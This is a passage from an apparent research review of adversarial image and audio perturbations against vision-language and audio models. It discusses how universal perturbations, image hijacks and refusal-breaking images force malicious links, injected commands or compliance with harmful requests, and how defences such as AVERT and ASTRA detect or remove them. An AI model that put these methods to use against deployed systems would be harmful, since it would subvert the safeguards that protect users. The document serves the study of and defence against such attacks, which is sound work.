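The number of distinct directions could be very different inside the network. For example, if a layer has a single unit that adds two pixel values, the perpendicular perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise its activation by 1, so they have the same effect on the layer. Real encoders also compress many pixel values into fewer numbers, and a convolutional network responds to a texture in much the same way wherever it appears. The five GoogLeNet perturbations look alike, and moving a fine texture by a few pixels can make it nearly perpendicular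 to the original. A hundred perpendicular pixel patterns might therefore all produce a shift in the same internal direction. A single pattern could also produce a different shift for every image and still fool the model, as long as each shift crosses some decision boundary.

We can't use the geometric theory to decide between these cases, because every quantity in it, from the normals to the curvature, describes how labels depend on pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets went a step further into the model by building perturbations from the singular vectors of hidden layers. Most of the results also come from convolutional classifiers, while the vision encoders in VLMs are usually transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which perturbations designed for convolutional networks run into difficulties on vision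 transformers.

Changing a label is also an easier goal than that of most attacks on VLMs. With a classifier that has 1,000 classes, v succeeds if it changes the label to any of the 999 wrong ones. For a VLM, a similar boundary could separate refusing a request from complying with it, and the theorems would apply if that boundary had the required shape. An attacker who wants one particular sentence has a far smaller target, and neither theorem shows that a single perturbation can reach it from most images.

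## What does a universal perturbation change in the vision encoder?

Khrulkov and Oseledets built universal perturbations from the hidden layers of image classifiers, and so mathematically linked pixel patterns to directions in the activations.

The layer's Jacobian J(x) relates small changes in the pixels of an image x to shifts in the layer's activations. Its leading right singular vector is the unit-length pixel change that produces the largest shift, and the matching left singular vector is the direction of that shift. For a single image, the most disruptive pixel pattern therefore shifts the activations in one specific direction.

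To find a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one matrix and compute its leading right singular vector, generalised to allow measures of length other than the Euclidean one. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so their algorithm computes only its products with vectors. The corresponding left singular vector has 64 blocks, one per image. With Euclidean length, each block is proportional to that image's shift J(x)v, and these shifts can differ between images. An attacker who wanted a shared shift would instead use the average Jacobian J̄, whose leading right singular vector maximises the length of the mean shift. If that perturbation fooled as many images as the original one, a shared direction would be enough to explain the attack.

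Their results also show that a longer internal shift does not necessarily do more damage. In VGG-19, the perturbation built from the second pooling layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled the network on 60% of images, while one built from a slightly later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and fooled it on 52%. Layers differ in size, so the singular values aren't strictly comparable, but the most effective perturbations tended to come from layers near the input. After the attack, the network usually gave its top class a fairly low probability. In one example, this probability fell as the perturbation grew, until the top two classes were about equally likely. That looks more like a loss of evidence than a push towards one wrong answer. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later used the same objective but limited the number of altered pixels.

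### Adding to the image or replacing it

A universal perturbation can also carry class information of its own. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared VGG-19's class scores for a photograph, a universal perturbation targeting the class "sea lion", and the sum of the two. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. When moderate random noise was added to the photograph instead, the scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the original.

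Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains dominant features and that images act like noise relative to them. This dominance was weaker in universal perturbations with no target class and absent in perturbations made for a single image. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) presents this explanation alongside the geometric one, which is based on the normals and curvature of decision boundaries.

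The main analysis uses one photograph and only the final class scores, so it provides no direct evidence about hidden layers. Comparisons of training data provide better support. If images are only background noise, the choice of training images shouldn't matter much. Perturbations trained on everyday scenes from other datasets did almost as well on ImageNet photographs as those trained on ImageNet itself. White images and random noise worked less well as training backgrounds.

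When applied to a different network, the perturbations often changed the label but rarely to the chosen one. Between unrelated classifiers, the "sea lion" perturbations changed 35–60% of labels but produced "sea lion" on at most 1.6% of images. Between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, the "sea lion" rate was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other.

If the perturbation dominates the image completely, it does something different from steering. A steering vector c turns the activation h(x) into h(x) + c, so differences between images remain. A perturbation that replaces the image turns every h(x) into the same activation c, and the differences vanish. The activation shift is then c − h(x), which varies with the image. If h̄ is the average clean activation and s² is the mean squared distance of the clean activations from h̄, then

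shared fraction = ‖c − h̄‖² / (‖c − h̄‖² + s²).

When c is at distance s from the average, the shared fraction is 0.5, and at distance 3s it is 0.9. A perturbation that erases the picture can therefore score highly on agreement if it sends every image far from the normal range. Comparing the spread of activations across images with and without the perturbation is a better way to distinguish steering from replacement, because steering leaves the spread unchanged while replacement shrinks it towards zero. Zhang and colleagues' correlations can't distinguish them, because adding a large enough constant vector would also outweigh the photograph's scores.

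### Which part of a VLM's encoder is easiest to attack?

Most vision encoders use attention to pass information between image patches, as the language model does between tokens. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked which part of this mechanism an attacker should target: the attention weights, the queries, the keys or the values.

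For each quantity, they looked for one perturbation, universal across images, that moves the quantity as far as possible from its clean value. They repeated the search for the early, middle and late layers and for all layers together. Then they asked three VLMs to name the main object in a picture and counted how often the perturbation changed the meaning of the answer. The table gives the percentages from their 2026 revision, with the middle-layer figure before the all-layer figure.

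| Target of the search | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 88.3 / 31.0 | 67.5 / 18.4 | 80.2 / 56.5 |
| Query vectors | 35.8 / 15.2 | 92.3 / 18.4 | 92.1 / 64.5 |
| Key vectors | 48.0 / 15.8 | 91.5 / 21.7 | 90.2 / 55.8 |
| Value vectors | 93.6 / 21.8 | 93.7 / 40.5 | 96.0 / 88.9 |

Middle-layer value vectors are the best target for attack in all three models. Kim and colleagues argue that value vectors carry the content that attention passes on, and that the middle layers combine this content across the image. They argue that attacking every layer wastes effort on parts that resist the attack.

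But the advantage is small in some comparisons. In Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the value vectors in all layers works nearly as well as attacking only the middle ones. In InstructBLIP, attacking the middle-layer queries comes within two points of attacking the values, and in LLaVA-1.5 attacking the attention weights comes within six. Some answers also change without any attack. When the models answered twice about the same clean image, 9.4% of the answer pairs from LLaVA-1.5, 3.5% from InstructBLIP and 20.4% from Qwen2.5-VL counted as different under Kim and colleagues' similarity measure, at a threshold of 0.9.

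These comparisons also do not establish that altered value vectors cause the wrong answers. They show that moving the value vectors is a good objective for the attacker, but the attacker changes pixels, so a perturbation optimised for that objective also changes the queries, keys and attention weights. To find the cause, one would run the model on the perturbed image with the clean value vectors restored and see whether the answer recovers, then do the same for the attention weights.

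The attack takes effect in the encoder, since it also works on other models that share that encoder. One perturbation made for an encoder called EVA-CLIP changed 94.1% of InstructBLIP's answers and 89.9% of MiniGPT-4's, although the two use different language models. MiniGPT-4's answers to clean images already differed 42.5% of the time. Another perturbation, made for a version of the CLIP encoder, reduced LLaVA-1.5's score on a standard visual question-answering test from 80.0 to 0.3, and the older LLaVA's from 56.6 to 2.1. Both models often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. Either a steering vector in the encoder's output or a loss of image information would transfer this way, because both language models receive the same altered vectors.

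### An objective without a destination

Writing V(x) for the value vectors of image x, Kim and colleagues choose v to maximise the average over images and target layers of

1 − cos(V(x), V(x + v)).

This rewards distance from the clean activation without specifying where the activation should move. Suppose that two images have the same clean value vector, (1, 0, 0), and that the perturbation changes it to (0, 1, 0) for one image and (0, 0, 1) for the other. Both changes score 1, just as they would if both images had moved to (0, 1, 0). The highest possible score is 2, for a value vector that points opposite to the clean one. Because clean vectors differ between images, reaching that score on every image would require a different shift for each. A high success rate for this attack is therefore not evidence of a shared direction.

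The objective doesn't rule one out either, and Kim and colleagues saw signs of convergence. They plotted the value vectors as heat maps, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Under attack, the maps for different images looked increasingly alike. In layer 23 of the CLIP encoder, for instance, vertical stripes appeared in the same places whatever the picture showed. A stripe means that one dimension has a similar value at many tokens, so the maps suggest that some dimensions have similar values across both images and tokens.

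This is the most direct evidence of how universal perturbations affect the encoder, but it rests on visual comparison of heat maps. Kim and colleagues report no cosine or shared fraction for the maps, and a few very large coordinates can dominate a heat map while thousands of smaller ones vary. They interpret the pattern as a severe loss of image-specific information, which would make it a case of replacement. They also found that attention in the language model became blurred, so the effect on the answer need not come from a constant vector passing through unchanged attention weights.

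*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) adds a target to this objective by pulling the same value vectors towards those of a chosen image. Activations that start in different places must still shift differently to end near the same target, so the shared fraction would again depend on how far away the target is.

### Directions that the next layer discards

Information can also disappear because a layer greatly shrinks the part of the activation that carries it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, studied this in encoder and language model layers of Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. A linear layer multiplies the component of its input along each right singular vector by the matching singular value. If a layer's singular values are 5, 1 and 0.001, an input along the last direction comes out a thousand times smaller and barely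 affects the layer's output.

For each token, they computed the share of the activation's squared length that lies along the ten directions with the smallest singular values, then averaged over the tokens. They measured this on 100 images, attacking each one separately with a method that pushes activations away from their clean values without using singular values. In two of the matrices that feed the feed-forward networks, the share along these ten directions rose, while the share along the ten directions with the largest singular values stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such trend.

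Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then built an attack that targets the discarded directions. In Qwen2.5-VL, it damaged image descriptions more than the same attack aimed at the amplified directions, which had only a minor effect. Their comparison between models is less convincing. They link the large damage in Qwen2.5-VL to it having the most near-zero singular values, but at a threshold of 0.001 they found such values in 24.9% of its matrices and 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's. The figure for Gemma 3, where the new attack added the least damage, is 12.2%.

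The study does not measure agreement across images or tokens. Its average over tokens uses squared components, so two tokens pushed in opposite ways along a discarded direction count the same as two pushed together. Tokens can also move along different combinations of the ten directions. The study does support the idea that untargeted attacks work partly by moving content into directions the next layer can't use. A steering vector entirely along such directions would have almost no effect through that layer, though it might still have an effect through another layer.

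### Agreement across views of one image

In *T-VSS*, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) computed the shared fraction, which they call the "shared-energy ratio", but across views of a single image. They attacked each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs separately, then made 64 views of each clean and attacked pair, using the unaltered pair and 63 random crops, flips and other alterations. For each view, they subtracted the clean features from the attacked ones at the output of the CLIP encoder to get an activation shift.

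| CLIP encoder | Mean cosine between views | Shared fraction across views |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 0.230 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.498 | 0.435 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.475 | 0.435 |

Sixty-four perpendicular shifts of equal length would have a shared fraction of 0.016, so the views clearly agree to some extent. But even in the best case, a single fixed vector reproduces less than half of the squared shift, although every view shows the same photograph with the same noise. Shifts of equal length with these cosines would have shared fractions of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.48. The measured values are lower because the shifts also vary in length.

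Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, found that cropping, compressing or blurring an attacked image moved its CLIP features in one dominant direction, while the features of a clean image scattered. They suggest that each alteration partly undoes the attack, so the features move back towards the correct class. Pushing the features further along this direction made CLIP more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

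The higher accuracy is possible because the attacker used the true label to compute the perturbation. The attack pushes a picture of a dog away from "dog" and a picture of a bridge away from "bridge", so reversing the push reveals the label. The direction therefore depends on what the picture shows, and agreement across views of one dog gives little reason to expect agreement between the dog and the bridge. A universal perturbation can't adapt to each image's label, so its shifts might agree more across images than those of image-specific attacks, or they might agree less across views. Applying Jang and colleagues' formula to different images under one universal perturbation would measure how much the shifts agree across images.

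Jang and colleagues also used the structure in the views to defend against attacks. They took the few directions that account for most of the differences between an attacked image and its altered views, then looked for one correction built from them that made CLIP's predictions more confident. On eight datasets, this raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on attacked images from 38.4% to 45.8%. The same number of random directions gave 38.2%, so the choice of directions matters. However, the average cosine between the attacked and clean features rose only from 0.347 to 0.374, so the correction fixed some predictions without restoring the clean activations. When the attacker took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 4.0% and 7.2% on the two datasets tested.

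### Disrupting an answer and choosing one

Most of these attacks succeed if the answer changes at all, whereas steering towards a chosen behaviour requires a particular change. Liu and Lao measured the two separately, and the rates given earlier were 66.4% for disruption and 0.756% for insertion. The disruption rate depends heavily on the mix of models, because BLIP-2, which was never affected, supplied a third of the pairs. That rate also comes from an automatic comparison of wording. An AI judge rated 46.6% of the pairs as substantially changed in meaning, which reduces the gap between disruption and insertion from about 88-fold to 62-fold.

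When some of the chosen content got through, it was usually only the general subject. An attack with the target phrase "tell me your card number" made a model describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. A web address appeared word for word only on a screenshot of code. Liu and Lao argue that insertion works best when similar text would already fit the picture. If so, the perturbation must combine with the image's content, as a steering vector would, because replacing that content completely would give the same result on every picture. But the evidence is thin, since by their rates the bill accounts for about 13 of the 50 cases, a photograph of a dog for 8 and a screenshot of a chat for none.

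Liu and Lao's leading explanation for BLIP-2's immunity is that the second network, which converts the attack image into faint noise, loses whatever would have affected BLIP-2. They also suggest that BLIP-2 may filter out the noise when it compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. This bottleneck alone can't explain the immunity, because InstructBLIP has the same kind of bottleneck and Kim and colleagues still changed over 90% of its answers.

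Inserting chosen content has been much more successful with sound. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes audio through an encoder. They generated a spoken command, recorded the encoder's output for it, and searched for one perturbation, universal across recordings, that pulls the output for any speech towards that target. If H(t) is the target at time step t and h(t) is the encoder's output for the perturbed recording, the perturbation minimises the average over recordings and time steps of

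1 − cos(h(t), H(t)).

The search never used the language model. On recordings from three other datasets, the model's transcript was exactly "Unlock the door" in 92.6% of cases on average and "I will delete your data" in 91.5%. The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" reached 72.8%, counting common misspellings. Random noise of the same maximum amplitude never produced any of the commands.

This shows that a universal perturbation can deliver a specific message through an encoder, at least in one audio model, but not that it does so through a steering direction. The target H(t) changes over time, as speech does, and the shift needed to reach it also depends on the original speech. If the attack reached its target exactly, it would replace that speech with the command, and the language model would respond as if someone had spoken the command. Ziv and colleagues report how often the command appears in the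 transcript, but not how closely the encoder's output matches the target or how similar the shifts are across recordings.

The contrast with images could therefore come from the attack's objective rather than the medium. Ziv and colleagues' attack has a target and produces the chosen words, while Kim and colleagues' untargeted attack mostly produces nonsense. Liu and Lao also had a target, but they passed it through a network that may have erased it. The task may matter too, since a model asked to transcribe speech can turn a command in the encoder's output directly into the same words in its answer. Adding only the audio shift's average over time steps to clean speech, as in the averaging test for encoded messages, would show how much of the attack depends on the sequence.

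## Do images that force a fixed output push activations in one direction?

An output-forcing image makes a VLM answer with text the attacker chose, often regardless of what the user asks. These images are a demanding test of the steering account because they must produce particular words, not just any wrong answer.

In *Image Hijacks*, an early systematic study, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) made images that each caused the open VLM LLaVA to give a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious website, repeat the user's message inside an email command, comply with harmful requests, or answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They optimised each image on one set of prompts and tested it on another. When no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the fixed sentence appeared word for word on 99% of new prompts, the email command worked on 73%, and the model complied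 with 92% of harmful requests. With a limit of 2, the sentence and the email command never appeared. The Eiffel Tower images needed much larger changes, and worked on 10% of questions with a limit of 16 and 85% with no limit.

These images are universal only across prompts. Each one starts from a particular picture, and images that forced the sentence on LLaVA never did so on another VLM, BLIP-2. When the image comes before the prompt, the causal mask makes activations at the image tokens the same for every prompt. Comparing the tokens within one attacked image, and then comparing different attacked images, is therefore a more informative test of whether the activations shift in a common direction.

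The text that a fixed image forces can vary with the prompt. The email command, for example, contains the user's own words. With the Eiffel Tower image, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. A constant vector could at most switch such behaviours on, and the model would have to supply the rest from the prompt and its own knowledge. The image also doesn't seem to work by making its tokens copy the words of an instruction. Bailey and colleagues report that an earlier group tried to match image embeddings to a prompt's embeddings but couldn't get them close enough to affect the model much. Bailey and colleagues found the same in informal experiments, so they optimised the image to reproduce the model's responses to the prompt instead.

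### The common push

A vector added to the value vector of every image token reaches every text token that attends to any part of the image. This would help an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this component, the common push, in attacked images whose clean originals they had. For each attention head,

common push = average over image tokens m of [v_m(x) − v_m(x₀)],

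where x is the attacked image, x₀ is the clean one, and v_m is the value vector of token m. They then removed the component along this direction from the value vectors of all image tokens, in every layer.

They tested two families of attack. The first follows Bailey and colleagues and uses one image for many questions. The second uses a separate image for each question and follows *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), which describes small perturbations that control each word of the output. Removing the common push stopped 54% of successful attacks in the first family and 90% in the second. Removing a random direction stopped 8%.

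Under the steering account, we would expect the opposite order. Different questions direct attention to different parts of an image, so a uniform push would be more useful in an attack that must work for all of them than in one made for a single question. Optimising over many questions may give an image several ways to force the same sentence, so that removing one often doesn't stop the attack. An image made for one question may also be more fragile and fail after any sizeable change to its value vectors.

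The random control doesn't rule out fragility, because it removes very little. Each head's value vectors have 128 dimensions, so a random direction accounts for on average 1/128 of their squared length, or about 0.8%. The common push may account for much more. A better control would remove a direction that is unrelated to the attack but accounts for as much of the squared length as the common push.

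Adding the common push to the clean image's value vectors would be a more informative test. It seems unlikely to force a long sentence every time, because about half of the attacks in the first family still work without the push and so must rely on changes that differ between tokens.

### All of the tokens or a few?

In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the attack depends on a small number of image tokens. They took an image that makes Qwen2-VL output a fixed string across prompts and replaced a short run of the image's tokens with zeros, moving the run along the whole sequence. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow ones.

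This looks incompatible with a push that every token carries, since deleting a few tokens should then leave most of the push in place. But the removal experiment can't show that every token carries it. Suppose an image has 100 tokens and the attack shifts only five of them, each by (20, 0). The mean shift is (1, 0), the same as if every token had shifted by (1, 0). Removing that direction from all tokens stops the attack in both cases, but the shared fraction across tokens is 1 for the uniform shift and 0.05 for the concentrated one.

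The two findings are therefore compatible if a few image tokens carry large shifts in similar directions. They are also compatible if the push is uniform across the image but the text tokens attend mainly to a few places in it. Measuring the shared fraction across the tokens of each attacked image, and the attention each token receives, would help distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters for the steering account because a shift in five tokens reaches only the text positions that attend to them, so the attack would depend on the attention weights as well as the values.

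Zhang and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that sets to zero the image tokens to which the model's last hidden state is most sensitive. When Nguyen and colleagues masked 5% of the tokens this way, average attack success fell below 2% on all four VLMs they tested, but the models' normal performance also fell by 5–20%. Setting a token to zero deletes all its content, so this result is equally compatible with a steering vector, an encoded message or anything else in those tokens.

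### Estimating the directions without the clean image

A defender normally sees only the attacked image, so the common push is impossible to compute. Nguyen and colleagues' defence, AVERT, compares the image with clean images in general. For each attention head, let μ(x) be the head's average output over the image and prompt tokens, and let μ̄ be the same average over 273 clean inputs. The difference μ(x) − μ̄ includes the attack, but also everything that makes this picture different from a typical one. To reduce the second part, AVERT divides by the variation that clean images normally show:

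w = B⁻¹(μ(x) − μ̄).

B is the second-moment matrix of the head's outputs on clean images, with a small constant added to its diagonal. It measures how much squared length, or energy, those outputs have along each direction. Suppose clean images have energy 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the new image differs from the average by (5, 2). The raw difference points mostly along the first axis, even though clean images often vary by 5 there. Dividing each component by the energy along its axis gives w = (0.05, 2), which points almost entirely along the second axis, where a difference of 2 is unusual.

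Removing this "whitened shift" from the image tokens stopped 93% of the single-question attacks and 43% of the many-question attacks, close to the results for the common push. A defender without the clean original can therefore stop about as many attacks. The whitened shift and the common push are still different directions, despite the similar results.

The whitened shift is based on an average, and an average misses changes that cancel. If the attack moves one output by +2 along some direction and another by −2, the mean shift is zero but the energy along that direction rises. AVERT therefore also looks for directions u with a high ratio

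λ(u) = uᵀC(x)u / uᵀBu,

where C(x) is the second-moment matrix for the input being checked. A direction with energy 8 in this input and 2 in clean images has a ratio of 4, and AVERT would choose it ahead of one with energy 50 against a usual 100. The directions with the highest ratios are the leading generalised eigenvectors of C(x) and B, which a standard matrix routine computes. AVERT combines them with the whitened shift into an "anomalous value subspace" for each head.

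Removing about four of AVERT's directions per head brought attack success close to zero, while removing 32 random directions per head left it at 36%. Removing 32 random directions is a much stronger control than removing one, since 32 of 128 dimensions hold on average a quarter of the value vectors' squared length. The attack clearly depends on particular directions, and on more than one of them.

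AVERT removes more directions in practice, with 16 per head in Qwen2-VL, 32 in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, and 64 in LLaVA. Qwen2-VL has 28 layers of 28 heads, so this adds up to 12,544 directions. In LLaVA, AVERT removes half of every head's value space. Nguyen and colleagues chose these sizes by inspecting development results, so fewer directions may be enough. Still, this intervention is much larger than subtracting one steering vector at one layer.

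### What the removal costs

The suspicious directions also carry ordinary visual content, so AVERT removes them only when the model's answer seems to depend on them. It lets the model answer normally and then applies two tests. The first measures how much removing the directions lowers the answer's log-probability, averaged over the three tokens where it falls most. The second replaces the user's question with an unrelated one, such as an arithmetic problem, and measures how likely the start of the original answer remains. If the answer fails either test, AVERT has the model answer again with the directions removed.

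In one example, an attacked street scene made Qwen2-VL describe two zebras in the woods. Removing the directions lowered the average log-probability of the caption's three most affected pieces by 5.91, about a 370-fold drop in probability, which exceeded the threshold of 3.59. The zebra caption also stayed nearly as likely when the model was asked unrelated questions. The repaired answer correctly identified a street. On development data, this gate caught 99.5% of successful attacks and also flagged 5.2% of clean answers.

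On the test attacks, AVERT reduced average success from 86–90% to at most 0.6% on each of the four VLMs, and the models kept 96–98.5% of their normal performance across 13 benchmarks. Qwen2-VL took about twice as long to answer. Performance fell more than average on some tasks, such as a text-reading benchmark where Qwen2.5-VL's score dropped from 86.1 to 76.8. When Nguyen and colleagues made the gate act more readily, allowing it to flag up to 30% of clean development answers, Qwen2-VL kept only 82.5% of its score on a test of open-ended questions, so the removal evidently damages many of the clean answers it is applied to.

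AVERT also reduced the success rate of Bailey and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL from 95.2% to 1.7%. Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several layers, and AVERT can act on them at each entry point because it edits the value vectors in every layer.

In two of the four test attacks, the model answers the user's question about the picture and then adds spam, a malicious link or an unrequested command. For instance, when asked whether a cassette player runs on both mains power and batteries, a model said that it probably does and then recommended the attacker's website. The model still used what the picture showed, so the attack can't have replaced the whole image with a message. Either a steering vector or an instruction hidden in a few tokens would leave the picture's content in place. AVERT brought the success rate of both attacks below 1%.

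Stopping the attacker's text doesn't always give the user a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues used another language model to judge the repaired answers, and it rated 60–70% of them as proper answers to the user's question. The figure was 86–96% for the single-question attacks but only 48–62% for Bailey and colleagues' attack. About half of the questions in that test concern an object that isn't in the picture. The model's answers to the clean image point out that the object is missing, but after the repair they often describe the missing dog or surfboard. Either the perturbation does further damage outside the removed directions, or the removal takes away what the model needs to detect that the object is missing. Applying the same removal to the clean images and asking the same questions would distinguish these explanations.

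### Does one direction work for every image?

AVERT computes its directions separately for each input, so its results can't show that all attacked images share a direction. Testing that requires computing a direction from some images and removing it from others.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, built ASTRA, a defence of this kind against images that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. For each of 16 attacked images, they hide random sets of image tokens, record how this changes the probability that the model begins to comply with a harmful request, and fit a linear model to find the 15 tokens that raise that probability most. They then compute the difference between the last token's activations with and without those 15 tokens. The average difference over the 16 images is a fixed vector, s.

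ASTRA removes s during the answer, at one layer and only at newly generated tokens. If h is the activation there and h₀ the average activation over many ordinary inputs, the new activation is

h − α · max(0, ‖h‖ cos θ) · s/‖s‖,

where θ is the angle between h − h₀ and s, and α sets the strength. When the activation lies on the far side of the average from s, the cosine is negative and nothing changes. This conditional step is meant to protect clean inputs.

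On Qwen2-VL, with pixel changes of at most 16, ASTRA reduced the success rate of such images from 67% to 6%, while steering with random noise left it at 65%. The test images differed from the 16 used to compute the vector, so one fixed direction can work across images for attacks on refusal. The choice of tokens also mattered. A vector computed by comparing the whole image with an empty one reduced the success rate only to 47%.

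This may be because any image changes the activations in a characteristic way. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) found that harmless and refusal-breaking images shift activations away from their text-only state in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 between the average shifts. Comparing an attacked image with no image, or with an empty one, may therefore capture the effect of adding a picture more than the effect of the attack. The common push avoids this problem because it is measured against the attacked image's own clean original.

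Images that force a fixed output are a harder case for a fixed vector, because the forced texts have little in common. Nguyen and colleagues fitted ASTRA's vectors to their own development data and compared ASTRA with AVERT and with masking 5% of the tokens. The table gives average attack success over four kinds of attack, then the share of normal performance the model kept, both in percent.

| Model | No defence | Fixed direction (ASTRA) | Token masking | Directions recomputed per image (AVERT) |
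|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1 / 100 | 81.4 / 100.5 | 1.8 / 90.4 | 0.6 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 / 100 | 81.6 / 101.8 | 0.6 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 98.0 |
| LLaVA | 90.1 / 100 | 1.9 / 73.9 | 0.1 / 80.3 | 0.1 / 96.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8 / 100 | 22.9 / 97.4 | 0.1 / 95.4 | 0.3 / 98.5 |

Steering along the fixed direction hardly reduced attack success on the two Qwen models. On LLaVA it stopped nearly every attack, but the model lost a quarter of its normal performance, so the steering may have been strong enough to disrupt any exact output. InternVL2.5 seems to provide the best evidence for a shared direction, because attack success fell by almost three quarters with little loss of normal performance.

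The repaired answers weaken that case. With ASTRA, InternVL2.5 properly answered the user's question for only 9.9% of the attacked inputs that Nguyen and colleagues checked, compared with 64.2% with AVERT. For Bailey and colleagues' attack alone, the attack succeeded only 29.7% of the time under ASTRA, but ASTRA recovered just 1.1% of the answers. In most cases, the steering prevented the exact target text without freeing the model from the attack. Steering can easily spoil a string like a web address without removing what causes the model to produce it.

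The failures on the Qwen models are just as hard to interpret, because ASTRA and AVERT differ in more than whether the direction is fixed. ASTRA subtracts one vector at one layer after the model has begun to answer, whereas AVERT removes thousands of directions from the image tokens at every layer. The steering may also have been too weak to do anything on the Qwen models, since their performance on clean inputs didn't fall. A fair comparison would compute AVERT's subspace from one set of attacked images, keep it fixed, and remove the same number of directions from the same places in other images.

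CARE, another defence that Nguyen and colleagues tested, comes closer to this because it removes the same predetermined subspace from every input. It stopped every attack on all four models, but the models kept only 5–56% of their normal performance. Because the damage was so large, the result is weak evidence about whether the attacks share a subspace. Attackers who know how ASTRA or AVERT works regain part of their success, which also suggests that the attacks can use directions other than those the defences remove.

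### One perturbation, several outputs

It is also hard to explain with a constant shift how one perturbation can force different outputs on different pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, created universal perturbations that do this, which they call "semantic-aware". Most are narrow frames around the image, covering about 8% of its pixels. The attacker assigns a word to each of several image classes, and the same perturbation makes the model output the word assigned to the picture's class.

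With two classes, one frame made Qwen2.5-VL give exactly the right word for 93% of images that had not been used to optimise the frame. The rate was 66% with five classes and 31% with nine. If the classes were equally common, a perturbation that forced the same word on every image would reach at most 50%, 20% and 11%, so the picture's own content must help to select the word. The frames were universal across images within the chosen classes, and far more precise than the faint noise of Liu and Lao, which delivered any of the attacker's content in under 1% of cases. But the frames are visible, and Li and colleagues optimised them directly against each model.

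If a perturbation completely replaced the images' activations, different images couldn't produce different words. Steering could in principle allow this, because it preserves differences between images that later layers can respond to. Li and colleagues propose a mechanism between these two, in which the perturbation moves all images to the same distant region of activation space and each image's content then shifts it slightly towards one of the chosen words.

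Suppose the clean activations of two images are (0, 4) and (0, −4), and the perturbation moves them to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The shifts are (10, −3) and (10, 3). Their shared fraction is 100/109, or 0.92, so by that measure the images moved almost identically. But if the model outputs one word when the second coordinate is positive and another when it is negative, the forced word depends entirely on a small difference that the common shift doesn't contain. Pure steering would have moved the activations to (10, 4) and (10, −4), keeping them as far apart as before.

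Li and colleagues tested one perturbation on LLaVA-1.5, using 100 images from five classes. They projected the model's penultimate-layer activations onto a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The clean images were widely scattered, while the perturbed images lay close together and far from the clean ones, in a separate cluster for each class. That matches the proposal, and the reduced spread suggests partial replacement more than pure steering.

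This evidence is weaker than it looks because the activations come from a layer only one step from the output. A model that outputs five different words for five classes will almost inevitably have five clusters there, whatever the cause. Likewise, any attack that replaces varied descriptions with a handful of words will probably bring the activations closer together. Plots of activations from the vision encoder's output or an early language-model layer would show more about how the perturbation works.

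Some failures also fit a common push combined with selection by content. During optimisation, Li and colleagues saw models assign high confidence to all the target words at once, sometimes giving a word that belonged to another class or combining parts of several. A push that makes every target more likely, followed by imperfect selection, would lead to such mistakes. A frame that encodes one instruction for each class might also cause them if the model follows the instructions unreliably. This encoded-message account also explains long outputs better. With two classes and a different 15-word sentence for each, the frames still succeeded on 78% of new images for Qwen2.5-VL and 83% for InternVL3. A frame covers many image tokens and could spread those 30 words among them.

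Changing the question affected some models much more than others. Li and colleagues optimised frames on 50 prompts and tested them on ten others. On new images, the average success rate was 75% on Qwen2.5-VL and 73% on InternVL3 but only 17% on LLaVA-1.5. If the image comes before the question, LLaVA's failures must arise at the text positions, where the same image tokens now have a different effect.

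Li and colleagues didn't add or remove any directions, so they described a common shift in the activations but didn't show that it causes the output. The addition test would be simple to run by averaging the shift over images from all classes, adding that vector to the activations of clean images at an early layer, and checking which words the model produces. If each class gave its own word, a constant push combined with the image's content would be enough to produce the different words, but if all classes gave the same word, the perturbation must shift different classes differently.

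## Do images that break refusal work through the refusal direction?

Images that break refusal are a fairer test of the steering account than images that force a fixed output, which can be any text. They all have the same effect, making the model comply with harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in text models without using any images. If these images work by steering, they should move activations against that direction, and reversing the move should restore refusal.

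### Choosing the refusal direction

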